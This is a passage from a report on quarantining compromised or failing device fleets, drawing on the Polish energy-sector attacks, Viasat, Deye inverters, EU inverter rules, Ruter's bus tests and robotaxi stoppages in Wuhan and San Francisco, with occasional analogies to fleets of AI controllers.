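The larger of the two heat plants supplies almost half a million customers. CERT Polska found signs of intrusion there going back to March 2025 but could not confirm that the same attacker was responsible for the earlier activity. By December the attacker controlled privileged accounts in the plant's Active Directory, the login service that also manages settings on the company's Windows machines. On 29 December the attacker used Active Directory to distribute the wiper across the network.

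The plant's antivirus software did not recognize the wiper, but a separate security program stopped it after detecting changes to decoy files it was monitoring. By then the wiper had started on more than 100 machines. The attacker tried again the same day with a slightly altered version, which the plant's defences also stopped.

In the attack's narrowest quarantine, the security program halted one process on each machine, and nobody had to locate the intruder or disconnect the plant. Halting the process did not remove the intruder, who also overwrote data on server disks by another method. An operator could likewise stop an AI agent when it touches a file or account it has no reason to use, but would still have to find out what else the agent had done.

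### From a wind farm to a heat plant

The smaller plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people. At around seven in the morning on 29 December, its steam turbine and the system that treats water for its industrial processes stopped. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so the staff assumed one of them had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. They restored the plant quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska, which knew about the other attacks, decided to investigate anyway.

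The investigators traced the attack to a small controller with a built-in cellular modem. The attacker had damaged the controller so badly that the investigators could recover no data from it. It had not been exposed to the internet. Its SIM card connected it to a private APN, a dedicated mobile data network that a grid operator sets up with a phone company (Help Net Security, *Previously unseen entry vector used to breach Polish energy plant*, 2026). The grid operator used the same network to communicate with wind farms.

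At one of those wind farms, the cellular router had a serial link to the RTU, as the grid operator required. It also had an ordinary network port, which connected its administration page to the farm's internal network. The grid operator had set no rules for this port. The attacker could reach it because they already controlled the farm's gateway. They logged in to the router several times in December. CERT Polska could not determine how they got the password, which the installer had changed from the default.

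The attacker entered the private network from the router and began scanning it on 18 December. They found the heat plant's controller, which still had its default administrator password. The controller was also connected to the plant's control network, so the attacker could use it to reach the machines that ran the turbine. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the wind farm and the heat plant had no direct relationship apart from the private network. An engineer who mapped only the plant's own connections would have seen a link to the grid operator but not the wind farm.

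On the morning of the attack, the intruder was active in the plant from about 5:30 to 10:10. The intruder stopped Siemens controllers and set new passwords on them so that staff could not simply restart them. Staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the intruder was still in the network. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs.

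The staff repaired the controllers before quarantining the plant because they thought they were correcting a contractor's mistake. While the cellular link remained open, the intruder might have stopped the controllers again. Disconnecting the plant first would have removed that risk over the cellular link. Copying the logs before the reset, if the locked controllers allowed it, might have helped investigators trace the source of the commands sooner. But taking more time to investigate first would have kept the turbine off longer in freezing weather.

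The intruder then reset the wind farm's router and gateway to hide the route. The router's older software version kept its event log through a factory reset, and this log helped CERT Polska reconstruct the attack.

### Isolating clients from each other

The attacker could cross from the wind farm to the heat plant because any device on the private network could open a connection to any other. CERT Polska recommends client isolation, a setting that blocks traffic between devices on such a network but still lets each one communicate with the grid operator's control system. On a network of 1,000 devices without client isolation, an intruder who takes over one can try to connect to the other 999, and there are 499,500 pairs of devices that can connect. With client isolation, the only permitted routes are the 1,000 between each device and the control system.

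Client isolation should cause little disruption to other services, since a wind farm rarely needs to send anything to a heat plant. Where two devices do need to communicate, CERT Polska advises the companies to assess what would happen if one of them were compromised. Unlike the quarantines in the previous section, client isolation is in force before anyone suspects an attack, so it doesn't depend on staff recognizing one.

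It would not have helped the farms the attacker entered from the internet, and it doesn't protect the devices from a compromised control system, because they have to accept that system's commands. CERT Polska therefore also tells plants to treat a private cellular network as untrusted, and like the internet if they can't check how it is configured. A plant should let the cellular device reach only the few machines it needs, monitor that traffic and replace every default password.

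CERT Polska asked several organizations with private networks of this kind and found that the open configuration was common in Poland. It believes the same is true in other countries, but gives no figures. Any fleet of AI-controlled devices that shares a cellular network could have the same weakness. A comparable rule for software agents would let each agent exchange messages with a central coordinator but no other agent, although a compromised coordinator could then reach them all.

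### What an earlier quarantine would have stopped

The two reports describe traces the attacker left on 8, 18, 21 and 25 December, before any equipment failed. CERT Polska does not say what a quarantine on those dates would have achieved, so the answers in the table below are inferences from its chronology. They assume that somebody noticed each trace the day it appeared, but investigators reconstructed these events afterwards.

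In the table, a site quarantine disconnects the site where the trace appeared from both the internet and the private network. A regional quarantine does this to every site in the same grid operator's area. A class quarantine disconnects all devices of the kind involved in the trace. A shared-network quarantine blocks traffic between devices on the private network but leaves their links to the grid operator open.

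| Trace | Site quarantine saves | Regional quarantine saves | Class quarantine saves | Shared-network quarantine saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December: changed settings on an operator computer at a farm | That farm | Farms in that area, and the heat plant if it is there too | Operator computers with the known password, but no RTUs | The heat plant |
| 18 December: scanning of the private network from a wind farm | That wind farm and the heat plant | Farms in that area and the heat plant | The heat plant, by disconnecting routers of that model | The heat plant |
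| 21 December: scanning inside the heat plant | The heat plant | Farms in that area and the heat plant | The heat plant, by disconnecting cellular controllers of that model | The heat plant |
| 25 December: login attempts at farms with Mikronika RTUs, and connections to controllers in the heat plant | One farm or the heat plant | Farms in that area, and the heat plant if it is there too | Mikronika RTUs, but not the more common Hitachi ones | The heat plant |

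Blocking traffic between devices on any of the four dates would have saved the heat plant but none of the farms. By the 21st the attacker was already inside the plant, but still seems to have needed the private network to get back in. They had tried and failed to log in to the plant's own firewall, and on the 29th they came through the cellular controller again. If they had left another way in that investigators missed, blocking traffic on the 21st or the 25th might have been too late.

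The grid operator could also have protected the heat plant by switching off the whole private network, but it would then have lost contact with every site that had no other link, which is the harm the attacker caused at the farms. Client isolation gives the heat plant the same protection without cutting off those sites.

The class column shows how traces of an attack can suggest the wrong device class. On 25 December the attacker scanned the network and tried to log in at every affected farm with Mikronika RTUs. Anyone who saw those attempts might have concluded that Mikronika's equipment was the problem and disconnected it, leaving exposed the Hitachi RTUs that most of the farms used. CERT Polska recovered these traces from Mikronika's logs, so the attacker may have done the same at the other farms without leaving a record that survived.

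Each farm had a gateway whose VPN login was open to the internet and needed only a password. An investigator who traced the logins on the operator computer would probably have found the gateway. If the farms' owners had then switched off remote login on all such gateways, they might have saved most of the farms and blocked the route to the heat plant. The main drawback would have been having to send maintenance staff to the sites. At some farms the gateway also carried the link to the grid operator, so the owners would have had to turn off only the login service.

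Changing the passwords alone might not have been enough, because the attacker had altered the gateway at the manufacturing company to keep access after a password change. Owners would need to check or rebuild each gateway before allowing remote logins again. The quarantine would also need a limit, because ordinary businesses use gateways from the same maker. Restricting it to gateways at grid connection points would have left other users unaffected.

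A regional quarantine looks like a poor choice on all four dates. The attacker entered the farms over the internet, so a farm in the next province was in as much danger as a neighbouring one. A regional quarantine would have disconnected healthy sites nearby and left vulnerable ones elsewhere connected. CERT Polska doesn't say where the farms are, so it's impossible to count how many it would have covered.

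Nobody was in a good position to make any of these choices. The evidence from the private network was in the phone company's logs, the scanning on the 21st was in the heat plant's logs, and the traces of the 25th were on RTUs at separate farms. A farm owner could disconnect a farm but had no authority over the heat plant or the private network. A company that runs its own fleet of AI controllers could collect this kind of evidence and act on it, but only if its contracts with carriers and suppliers allow it to see their logs and ask them to cut connections.

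### Viasat, February 2022

An attack on the satellite company Viasat also cut off remote access to energy equipment without stopping generation. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how, on 24 February 2022, an attacker entered the management network of its KA-SAT satellite service through a misconfigured VPN device and sent legitimate management commands that overwrote data in customers' modems, so the modems could no longer connect. The company reports no AI component in the attack.

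Viasat first noticed hostile traffic from several modems in Ukraine at 03:02 UTC. Staff tried to force those modems offline, but others appeared and continued the attack. Starting about 73 minutes after the first detection, large numbers of modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over about 45 minutes. Disconnecting individual modems could not have stopped this, because the destructive commands came from the management network that all the modems depended on.

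The damage stayed within one consumer-oriented partition of the satellite network. Another company ran that partition for Viasat. Government and mobile customers whom Viasat managed directly kept their service, although they used the same satellite. The Polish private network had no comparable barrier between the wind farm and the heat plant. Viasat's account doesn't show whether the partition blocked the attacker or the attacker never tried to cross it.

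The victims inside the partition included wind farms in central Europe, according to the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*. Germany's federal cybersecurity office classed the loss of remote maintenance at German turbines as collateral damage, Basic Thinking (2022) reported. The German manufacturer Enercon lost normal remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022). Enercon said in a statement carried by evwind that the turbines were in no danger and would keep generating in automatic mode.

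Restoring the connections took much longer than breaking them. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems to distributors in the first five weeks. By 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack, Enercon had reconnected just over 95 percent of the affected turbines, according to evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Its service teams were still working around the clock on the rest.

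## Cutting the remote link to one make of device

In November 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working and displayed an error message. Inverters turn the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that homes and grids use, and many connect over the internet to their maker's servers for monitoring and software updates. No AI component was involved, and nobody has shown that an intruder was. The case is still relevant here because a person or a rule stopped part of a device class in several countries without asking the owners.

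### The Deye shutdown

The size of the shutdown is in dispute. Deye told heise online (*Photovoltaics*) that only "a few inverters" had shown the message, all in the United States. The blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* describes a photograph of the message, which also named Pakistan and the UK as places where the inverter was not permitted. The post collects owners' reports from Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama too. The problem probably reached beyond the US mainland, but these reports are forum posts and don't establish how far. Reuters could not establish how many inverters were affected.

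Accounts of the cause also differ. Three people told Reuters that the inverters "were disabled from China", according to the article reproduced in thinc.blog's *Did China Build “Kill Switches” into Solar Devices?* (2025). Deye denied controlling any device remotely. It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorized, and that a failed check triggers the message automatically. The company said the check exists because its contracts forbid distributors from selling products in the United States without American safety certification.

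There was also a commercial motive. The American company Sol-Ark sells inverters that Deye makes and, according to the blog post, has held exclusive US rights to them since 2018. EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024), which compete with Sol-Ark, noted that the messages on the screens referred to exclusivity agreements. Sol-Ark replied that it had no control over Deye's actions and offered the affected households a replacement at a reduced price.

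The two explanations may be closer than they sound. According to the blog post, Sol-Ark's statement implied that Deye inverters without an internet connection kept working. If so, the shutdown depended on the link to Deye, whether an employee sent a command or the inverter looked itself up in a list. Either way, Deye controlled the shutdown, and neither the owner nor the dealer could override it.

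One commenter on the blog post claimed to have spent 16 days without power or water at a house in Costa Rica with a European version of the inverter, until Deye supplied an unlocking code. Nobody has verified this comment, but it illustrates two risks of stopping a class of devices by remote command. A house that depends on its inverter loses everything that runs on it, and a maker that selects devices by brand and country will make mistakes if its records don't show where each one ended up.

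An AI controller that needs its vendor's licence server or hosted model could stop in the same way. Its operator should find out before an incident who else can stop the controller, and whether the operator can restart it without their help.

### Lithuania's cut of the link

On 12 November 2024, three days before the blog post's date for the Deye shutdown, Lithuania's parliament voted to take this remote control away from Chinese manufacturers. LRT (2024), the public broadcaster, reported 79 votes in favour, one against and six abstentions. The law covers solar plants, wind farms and batteries of more than 100 kilowatts. According to ESMC, the trade association of European solar manufacturers, it bars entities from countries Lithuania considers a threat to its national security from remotely changing the plants' output or switching them on and off.

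The law leaves the equipment in place. pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* explains that it restricts only a manufacturer's remote access without a third party in between, not sales or installation. pv magazine (2024) reported that new plants had to comply from 1 May 2025 and existing ones by 1 May 2026. In this report's terms, Lithuania ordered a permanent cut of the command link for one device class, defined by the maker's country and the size of the plant.

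The size limit makes the rule practical. Lithuania had just over 1,000 solar and wind farms above 100 kilowatts, few enough for officials to check, and their owners can probably afford a firewall or a local maintenance company. But the limit excludes household systems, which could matter just as much if someone switched off enough of them at once. The energy minister told Reuters that the government might extend the restriction to smaller rooftop systems.

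The third party also needs monitoring, because if most owners hire the same local company to apply the manufacturer's updates, an intruder who takes over that company would regain the access that the law removed. The company can at least inspect an update before installing it.

### The European Union's restriction on funding

The European Commission took a different measure in April 2026, when it stopped EU money from paying for inverters made by suppliers from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It sent the guidance to financial institutions without announcing it publicly. *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS* (ESS News, 2026) reported that the ban covers solar, wind and battery projects of every size, including inverters made in Europe by companies that those countries own or control. Advanced projects could apply for an exemption if they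 were ready for approval by 1 November 2026.

Investors and the renewable energy industry asked for more time, but the Commission kept its deadline, which has now passed, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). The Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság stresses in *Távolról is belenyúlhatnak a napelemek működésébe* (2026) that the measure is a condition for funding, not an import ban. A developer who takes no EU money can still buy a Chinese inverter unless another law forbids it.

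The funding rule mainly slows the growth of the class. Világgazdaság writes that existing systems must gradually change over too, but *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears* (Abnett, Twidale and Chestney) reported in June that the rule applied only to new and unfinished projects. That left more than 200 gigawatts (GW) of Chinese-made inverters connected to Europe's grid. If an attacker gained control of some of them, the rule would not help anyone disconnect them.

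### Arguments for and against the restrictions

No public evidence shows that a manufacturer has attacked a European grid, so supporters argue from what one could do. In *EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats* (Pacheco, 2026), a Commission official said that the risk assessment drew on classified and unclassified evidence from several member states, and that in the worst case certain countries could cause blackouts. Reuters also reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Its two anonymous sources did not say how many devices were found or name the manufacturers, and the US Department of Energy said that such functions might have no malicious purpose.

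The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU answered that Chinese inverters had proved reliable and that treating ordinary commercial technology as a security threat would harm competition. China's government complained that the EU had acted "without any factual evidence", ESS News reported. Part of the evidence is classified, so outsiders can't judge it. However, the Deye case is strong evidence that a maker can build in a way to stop its inverters, whatever its motive.

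Installers and investors worry more about supply. *EU's phase-out of China-made inverters gets a reality check* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the European Investment Bank expected to have to abandon many projects under a strict phase-out. Buyers would also have to replace the lower prices, guarantees and technical support that Chinese makers offer. The head of the Czech Solar Association, which counts Huawei among its members, predicted that installations would fall by at least two-thirds over the next one to three years.

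European manufacturers, who would profit from the demand, reply that they can meet it. PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* (2026) reports ESMC's claim that EU factories can already make more than 100 GW of inverters a year. European models cost 20 to 40 percent more, but the inverter is a small part of a solar plant, so the whole system costs only about 2 percent more. ESMC cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that small projects would cost 1.7 to 4.3 percent more.

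Wood Mackenzie also expects the restrictions to reduce solar and storage installations across the EU by 3 percent between 2027 and 2030, according to pv magazine's *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026). This is far less than the Czech forecast, partly because the 3 percent is an average that includes countries and projects with little EU money. The loss could be much greater where most installations depend on subsidies. In Latvia and Estonia, 70 percent of household systems receive some EU support.

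The policy has a weakness that neither camp dwells on. Christoph Podewils, who runs ESMC, told Reuters that every inverter manufacturer can reach its inverters over the internet to update them. If so, replacing a large Chinese make with an equally large European one removes a possibly hostile owner but leaves one set of servers through which an intruder could reach many gigawatts. Keeping each make small would reduce this risk, but a country-of-origin rule doesn't do that. *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes a draft that would target individual companies, which would fit the device class better but would not limit its size either.

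### Why a grid cannot lose a large class at once

An electricity grid has to produce as much power as its customers use at every moment. In continental Europe, generators turn in step with an alternating current that has a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. If the grid loses a lot of generation, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, automatic equipment starts to disconnect customers, and more generators may switch off to avoid damage.

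Grid operators keep several reserves to prevent this. The fastest consists of power stations and batteries that automatically raise their output within seconds when the frequency drops. Slower reserves then take over, so the fast one is available again after about 15 minutes. European rules adopted in 2017 require continental Europe's fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Anyone writing a quarantine plan should check that this figure is still current.

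Three gigawatts is only 1.5 percent of the 200 GW of Chinese-made inverters in Europe. Experts quoted in a Reuters article republished by TechCentral said control of 3 to 4 GW could disrupt supplies widely, which fits the size of the reserve. The 200 GW is spread across many makes with separate servers, so no single intrusion would reach all of it. However, one popular make could easily exceed the limit.

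The grid reacts the same way whether an attacker or a defender switches the inverters off. A grid operator who discovers a compromise in a large class of devices and stops every one immediately could therefore cause the blackout the attacker wanted.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz inverters

Germany found a similar danger in its technical rules. Older solar inverters there switched off when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz, slightly above normal. A high frequency means the grid has too much power, so switching off is the right response for any one inverter, and this caused no trouble while solar power was rare.

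But as panels spread, so many inverters had the same setting that on a sunny day a small rise in frequency could have switched off many gigawatts at once, turning a slight surplus of power into a shortage larger than the grid's fast reserve. From 2012, Germany required many existing installations to be retrofitted so that they no longer all switched off at the same frequency. No attacker or AI component was involved. The danger arose because the whole class of devices could enter a safe state together, even though it was safe for any one of them to do so.

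Staggering the response can keep a surplus from becoming a large shortage. Suppose 10 GW of inverters are running and the grid has a surplus of 1.5 GW. If they all switch off at 50.2 Hz, the surplus becomes a shortage of 8.5 GW. If instead a tenth switch off at 50.2 Hz and further tenths at slightly higher frequencies, the first two groups remove 2 GW, the frequency falls, and the other eight groups keep running.

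The operator of a fleet of AI controllers should look for such settings. A rule such as "stop if the hosted model doesn't respond for ten seconds" may be sensible for each controller, but if they all use it, a brief failure of the model would stop the whole fleet. Giving the controllers different delays, or letting most of them fall back to fixed rules, would avoid this.

### Stopping 9 GW in blocks

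Suppose a grid operator learns that an intruder controls the update servers for one make of inverter. The inverters have a combined capacity of 9 GW and are running at 60 percent of it, so stopping them all would remove 5.4 GW, nearly twice what the fast reserve can cover.

The operator could instead stop them in blocks of at most 1 GW, which takes six steps. A block of 3 GW would use the entire fast reserve, leaving none for an ordinary fault such as a power station failing in the same minute. Waiting 15 minutes between blocks gives other power stations time to replace the lost output, so the last block starts to shut down 75 minutes after the first.

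| Minutes after the start | Output stopped in this step | Output still running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 GW | 4.4 GW |
| 15 | 1 GW | 3.4 GW |
| 30 | 1 GW | 2.4 GW |
| 45 | 1 GW | 1.4 GW |
| 60 | 1 GW | 0.4 GW |
| 75 | 0.4 GW | 0 |

The greatest danger passes before the 75 minutes are over. After the third step, 2.4 GW is still running and the grid is short of the 1 GW it has just lost. If the intruder switched off the rest at that moment, the shortage would be 3.4 GW, more than the reserve can cover. Once other power stations have replaced 0.4 GW of that loss, the shortage would be 3 GW, which is within the reserve. This should happen between the 30th and 45th minute, provided nothing else fails.

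The plan needs 5.4 GW of spare generation and a way to stop each block without the maker's servers, which the intruder controls. Large solar farms often have a separate link to the grid operator, but most rooftop inverters don't. Opening the switch that supplies a neighbourhood would stop its inverters but also black out its houses. Spreading each block over many regions would also be wise, because losing 1 GW in one province could overload the lines that carry replacement power into it.

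The operator could also wait until after sunset, when solar inverters produce nothing and stopping them removes no power. It could then arrange other generation overnight and keep the inverters off the next morning. But waiting leaves the intruder in control for the rest of the day, and it doesn't work for inverters attached to batteries, which may be most useful in the evening.

### Cutting the link before stopping anything

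If these inverters behave like the Polish farms that kept generating without communication, cutting only the command link would leave all 5.4 GW on the grid at first. The operator could then cut the link for the whole class at once, without dividing it into blocks or arranging spare generation. This is usually the better first move for a class that supplies an essential service, as long as the devices can run safely on their own.

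But cutting the link does not stop malicious code that is already on the inverters. The code may be set to switch them off at noon on a certain day, or when they lose contact with the server. No short test would reveal a timer set for next week, but an operator could test for the loss-of-contact trigger by cutting the link to a small group first, perhaps 50 megawatts, and watching it for an hour before cutting the rest.

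Removing the code takes much longer than cutting the link, because the operator has given up the easiest way to send clean software. If the 9 GW consists of 10-kilowatt rooftop systems, there are 900,000 inverters to visit. A thousand technicians who each manage six a day would need 150 working days. In practice the operator would probably cut the link everywhere and shut down the inverters it considers most likely to carry the code one block at a time, while accepting some risk from the others.

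An attempt to cut the remote link may fail. heise online's *Balcony power plants* describes German owners who had blocked the addresses of Deye's update servers in their home routers. Deye had offered a free external relay, a safety switch that its small inverters lacked, but these owners had not installed it. An update apparently reached their inverters from other addresses, and without the relay the inverters then stopped supplying power. A router that blocks everything except a few approved destinations would have been harder to get around, but it would not stop a device from connecting through its own cellular radio, like those that Reuters' sources described.

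### Ruter's tests of Yutong buses

The Norwegian public transport company Ruter examined a similar remote link in 2025, before any publicly known misuse of it. Ruter compared a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong with a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The testers worked inside a disused mine to keep outside signals from affecting the results, according to Particle.news' *Oslo Probe Finds Remote Access on Chinese E-Buses, Triggering Fixes and Reviews*.

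Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could connect to each bus for software updates and diagnostics. A mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card also gave access to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Yutong rejected this in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, saying that it sends updates only with the operator's approval and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control.

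Both statements could be true, because Ruter was describing what the connection makes possible and Yutong was describing how it uses the connection. Since an intruder who took over the connection would not ask for approval, a quarantine plan has to start from what the connection makes possible.

The bus was easy to isolate because its systems were only loosely connected and a single route led from outside to the critical functions, so Ruter could cut the link in one place. As a milder measure, Ruter found that it could delay incoming signals long enough to inspect an update before it reached the bus, and it said it was already introducing such controls. This keeps the benefits of the link, but it only works if inspectors can recognize a harmful update. That would be especially hard with a new version of a learned model, because its file consists mostly of numbers that nobody can read as instructions.

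Cutting the link altogether would deprive Ruter of remote diagnostics and updates, and perhaps other services. Particle.news' *Norway Disables SIM Modules in Chinese E‑Buses After Remote Access Test* states that Ruter removed SIM cards and that the buses lost satellite positioning, passenger information and communications as a result. The same site's other summary says only that removing the SIM cards was an option, so it is uncertain whether Ruter did so. If one card does carry all these services, a bus could still drive its route without the card, but passengers would not know when it was coming and the control room would not know where it was.

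The VDL bus had no wireless updates and so no comparable opening, but electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) points out that it can't receive wireless fixes either. To fix a software flaw, a mechanic would have to connect to each bus in turn. A bus company can manage this because its vehicles return to a depot.

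## Robotaxi fleets: stopping, clearing an area and restricting a road type

Each of Ruter's buses has a driver who can pull over if something goes wrong, but a robotaxi has only software to drive it. That software includes learned AI models that recognize the car's surroundings and decide how it should move. The documented cases are faults and safety restrictions, and nobody has reported an attack behind any of them. They are still useful because an operator would have to stop the same kind of car on the same kind of street if its fleet were hijacked.

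### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stalled on roads in Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, which ran hundreds of cars in the city. Traffic police began receiving reports at about 8:57 p.m., according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026).

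Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with fast traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, and got out without help when nobody came. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some people sat in their cars for nearly two hours. Another passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

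The police reported no injuries. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), mentions several rear-end collisions without naming a source, but the Spanish news agency EFE reported that there were no accidents.

The only official explanation is the police's preliminary finding of a "system failure". On 2 April a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish their conclusions, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). But by late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), and in September FintecDaily wrote that Baidu still had not.

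According to an unofficial explanation in a commentary by 数智研究社, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum-risk strategy" that made each one stop where it was. A passenger recalled that customer service blamed a network fault, which fits this account but doesn't confirm it. If the account is right, the platform was a shared dependency, and quarantining the fleet by cutting the command link would have stopped the cars in the same places as the fault did.

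A draft national standard completed in June would change this. According to 数智研究社, it requires a car's own software to keep reasonable control of the car when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. If a fleet met the standard, its cars could lose their command link without stopping in fast traffic, so the operator could cut the link as a mild first measure.

### A freeze on licences and a restart by district

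Baidu stopped taking orders across Wuhan the day after the stoppage, and in April the national authorities suspended new robotaxi licences. The suspension barred companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting test projects or expanding to new cities, according to EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026). Like the EU's funding rule for inverters, it limited the growth of a device class without removing existing devices.

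The freeze also covered Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not stopped in Wuhan. This was a reasonable precaution while nobody outside Baidu knew whether other companies' cars had the same weakness, and it inconvenienced few passengers. The companies bore most of the cost. Baidu's shares fell 3.9 percent and its rivals' fell less, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Regulators finished an industry-wide safety review in late June and gradually resumed issuing permits.

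Wuhan residents began seeing Apollo Go cars on the streets in early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, people could order rides in three districts, 凤凰网 reported. FintecDaily describes a cautious restart on the edge of the city, away from the busiest roads, and says customers in one district waited a long time without getting a car.

Restarting by district limits how many people a second stoppage would strand. If the fault lay in the cloud platform, a staged restart would not fix it, because cars in all three districts would presumably still depend on that platform. To make the smaller service more reliable than the old one, Baidu would need to repair the platform or change what the cars do when it is unavailable.

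### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopped in the streets. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then waits until someone answers, which usually happens promptly. According to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut, but sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders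 press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is about two for every car that operated in the area.

This resembles the problem with Germany's 50.2 Hz inverters. Requesting remote assistance is sensible when one car is uncertain, but the whole fleet became uncertain on the same afternoon. Suppose a company has 20 remote assistants, each of whom needs a minute to answer a request. If 300 cars send requests at once, the last one waits 15 minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

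The order in which staff answer matters too. As Stanford CIS noted, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free a particular car first. An assistant who sees each car separately might give a blocked car permission to proceed.

The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters, according to a hearing summary from SFCTA, the local transportation authority. Waymo told the utilities regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, officials showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars.

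Waymo's explanation concerns the backlog, but the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car without a connection can't receive an answer even if an assistant is free. It's unclear how many of the stoppages were caused by lost connections.

Eventually Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo also announced a software update to make the cars cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The update should reduce the load on remote staff, but it removes some human checks that Waymo had considered worthwhile. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, argued that the episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s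 San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

### Why a stop order needs somewhere to stop

The safe state of a moving car depends on where it is. Stopping in its lane takes seconds and requires little of the software, but may leave passengers in fast traffic. Reaching the roadside takes longer and requires the car to change lanes safely. Returning to a depot clears the street, but the car has to drive normally for many minutes. On an elevated road without a hard shoulder, the nearest safe place may be beyond the next exit.

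If the software is working properly, the operator can stop accepting new passengers, let the cars finish short trips and send them to park. A compromise makes this harder because the cars would be driving on software that the operator may no longer trust. If an intruder has taken over only the command link, the operator could cut it and let the car's own software park. If the driving model itself is compromised, the car needs a separate, simpler controller to bring it to the roadside, or it may have to brake where it is.

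Even pulling over can injure someone. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which leaving the traffic lane would have been the right response. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

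A stop order also needs staff to clear the cars. Suppose 100 cars stop at once and the company has 20 crews, each of which takes half an hour to reach a car, check it and drive it away. The crews need two and a half hours to clear the streets. If the company instead stops 20 cars every half hour, the work takes just as long, but no more than 20 cars are blocking traffic at any time. But 80 suspect cars are still driving at the start, which may be unacceptable if they could hit someone.

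Companies can make a sudden stop less disruptive by choosing parking places in advance and keeping enough crews on duty. Otherwise, police and firefighters have to deal with the stopped cars, just when they may have a larger emergency. According to SFCTA, San Francisco officials and Waymo agree that the city's first responders already do too much of this work.

### Clearing an area in California

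In April 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted rules that let officials clear robotaxis from an emergency area. The rules carry out AB 1777, a 2024 state law, and the emergency provisions have applied since July 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency response officials may send a manufacturer an electronic geofencing directive, which marks an area that its cars must leave or avoid.

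The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave the area. The announcement describes a stricter intended result, in which cars inside the area must exit and no others may enter during the incident. If the manufacturer breaks this rule, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit, depending on the circumstances.

The definition of an "avoidance area" is closer to the two-minute duty. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department accepted commenters' objection that its draft went beyond the law and changed the definition. In the final version, an avoidance area is one that the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid for the period the official sets or extends. A company can therefore send the direction on time while some of its cars are still inside the area.

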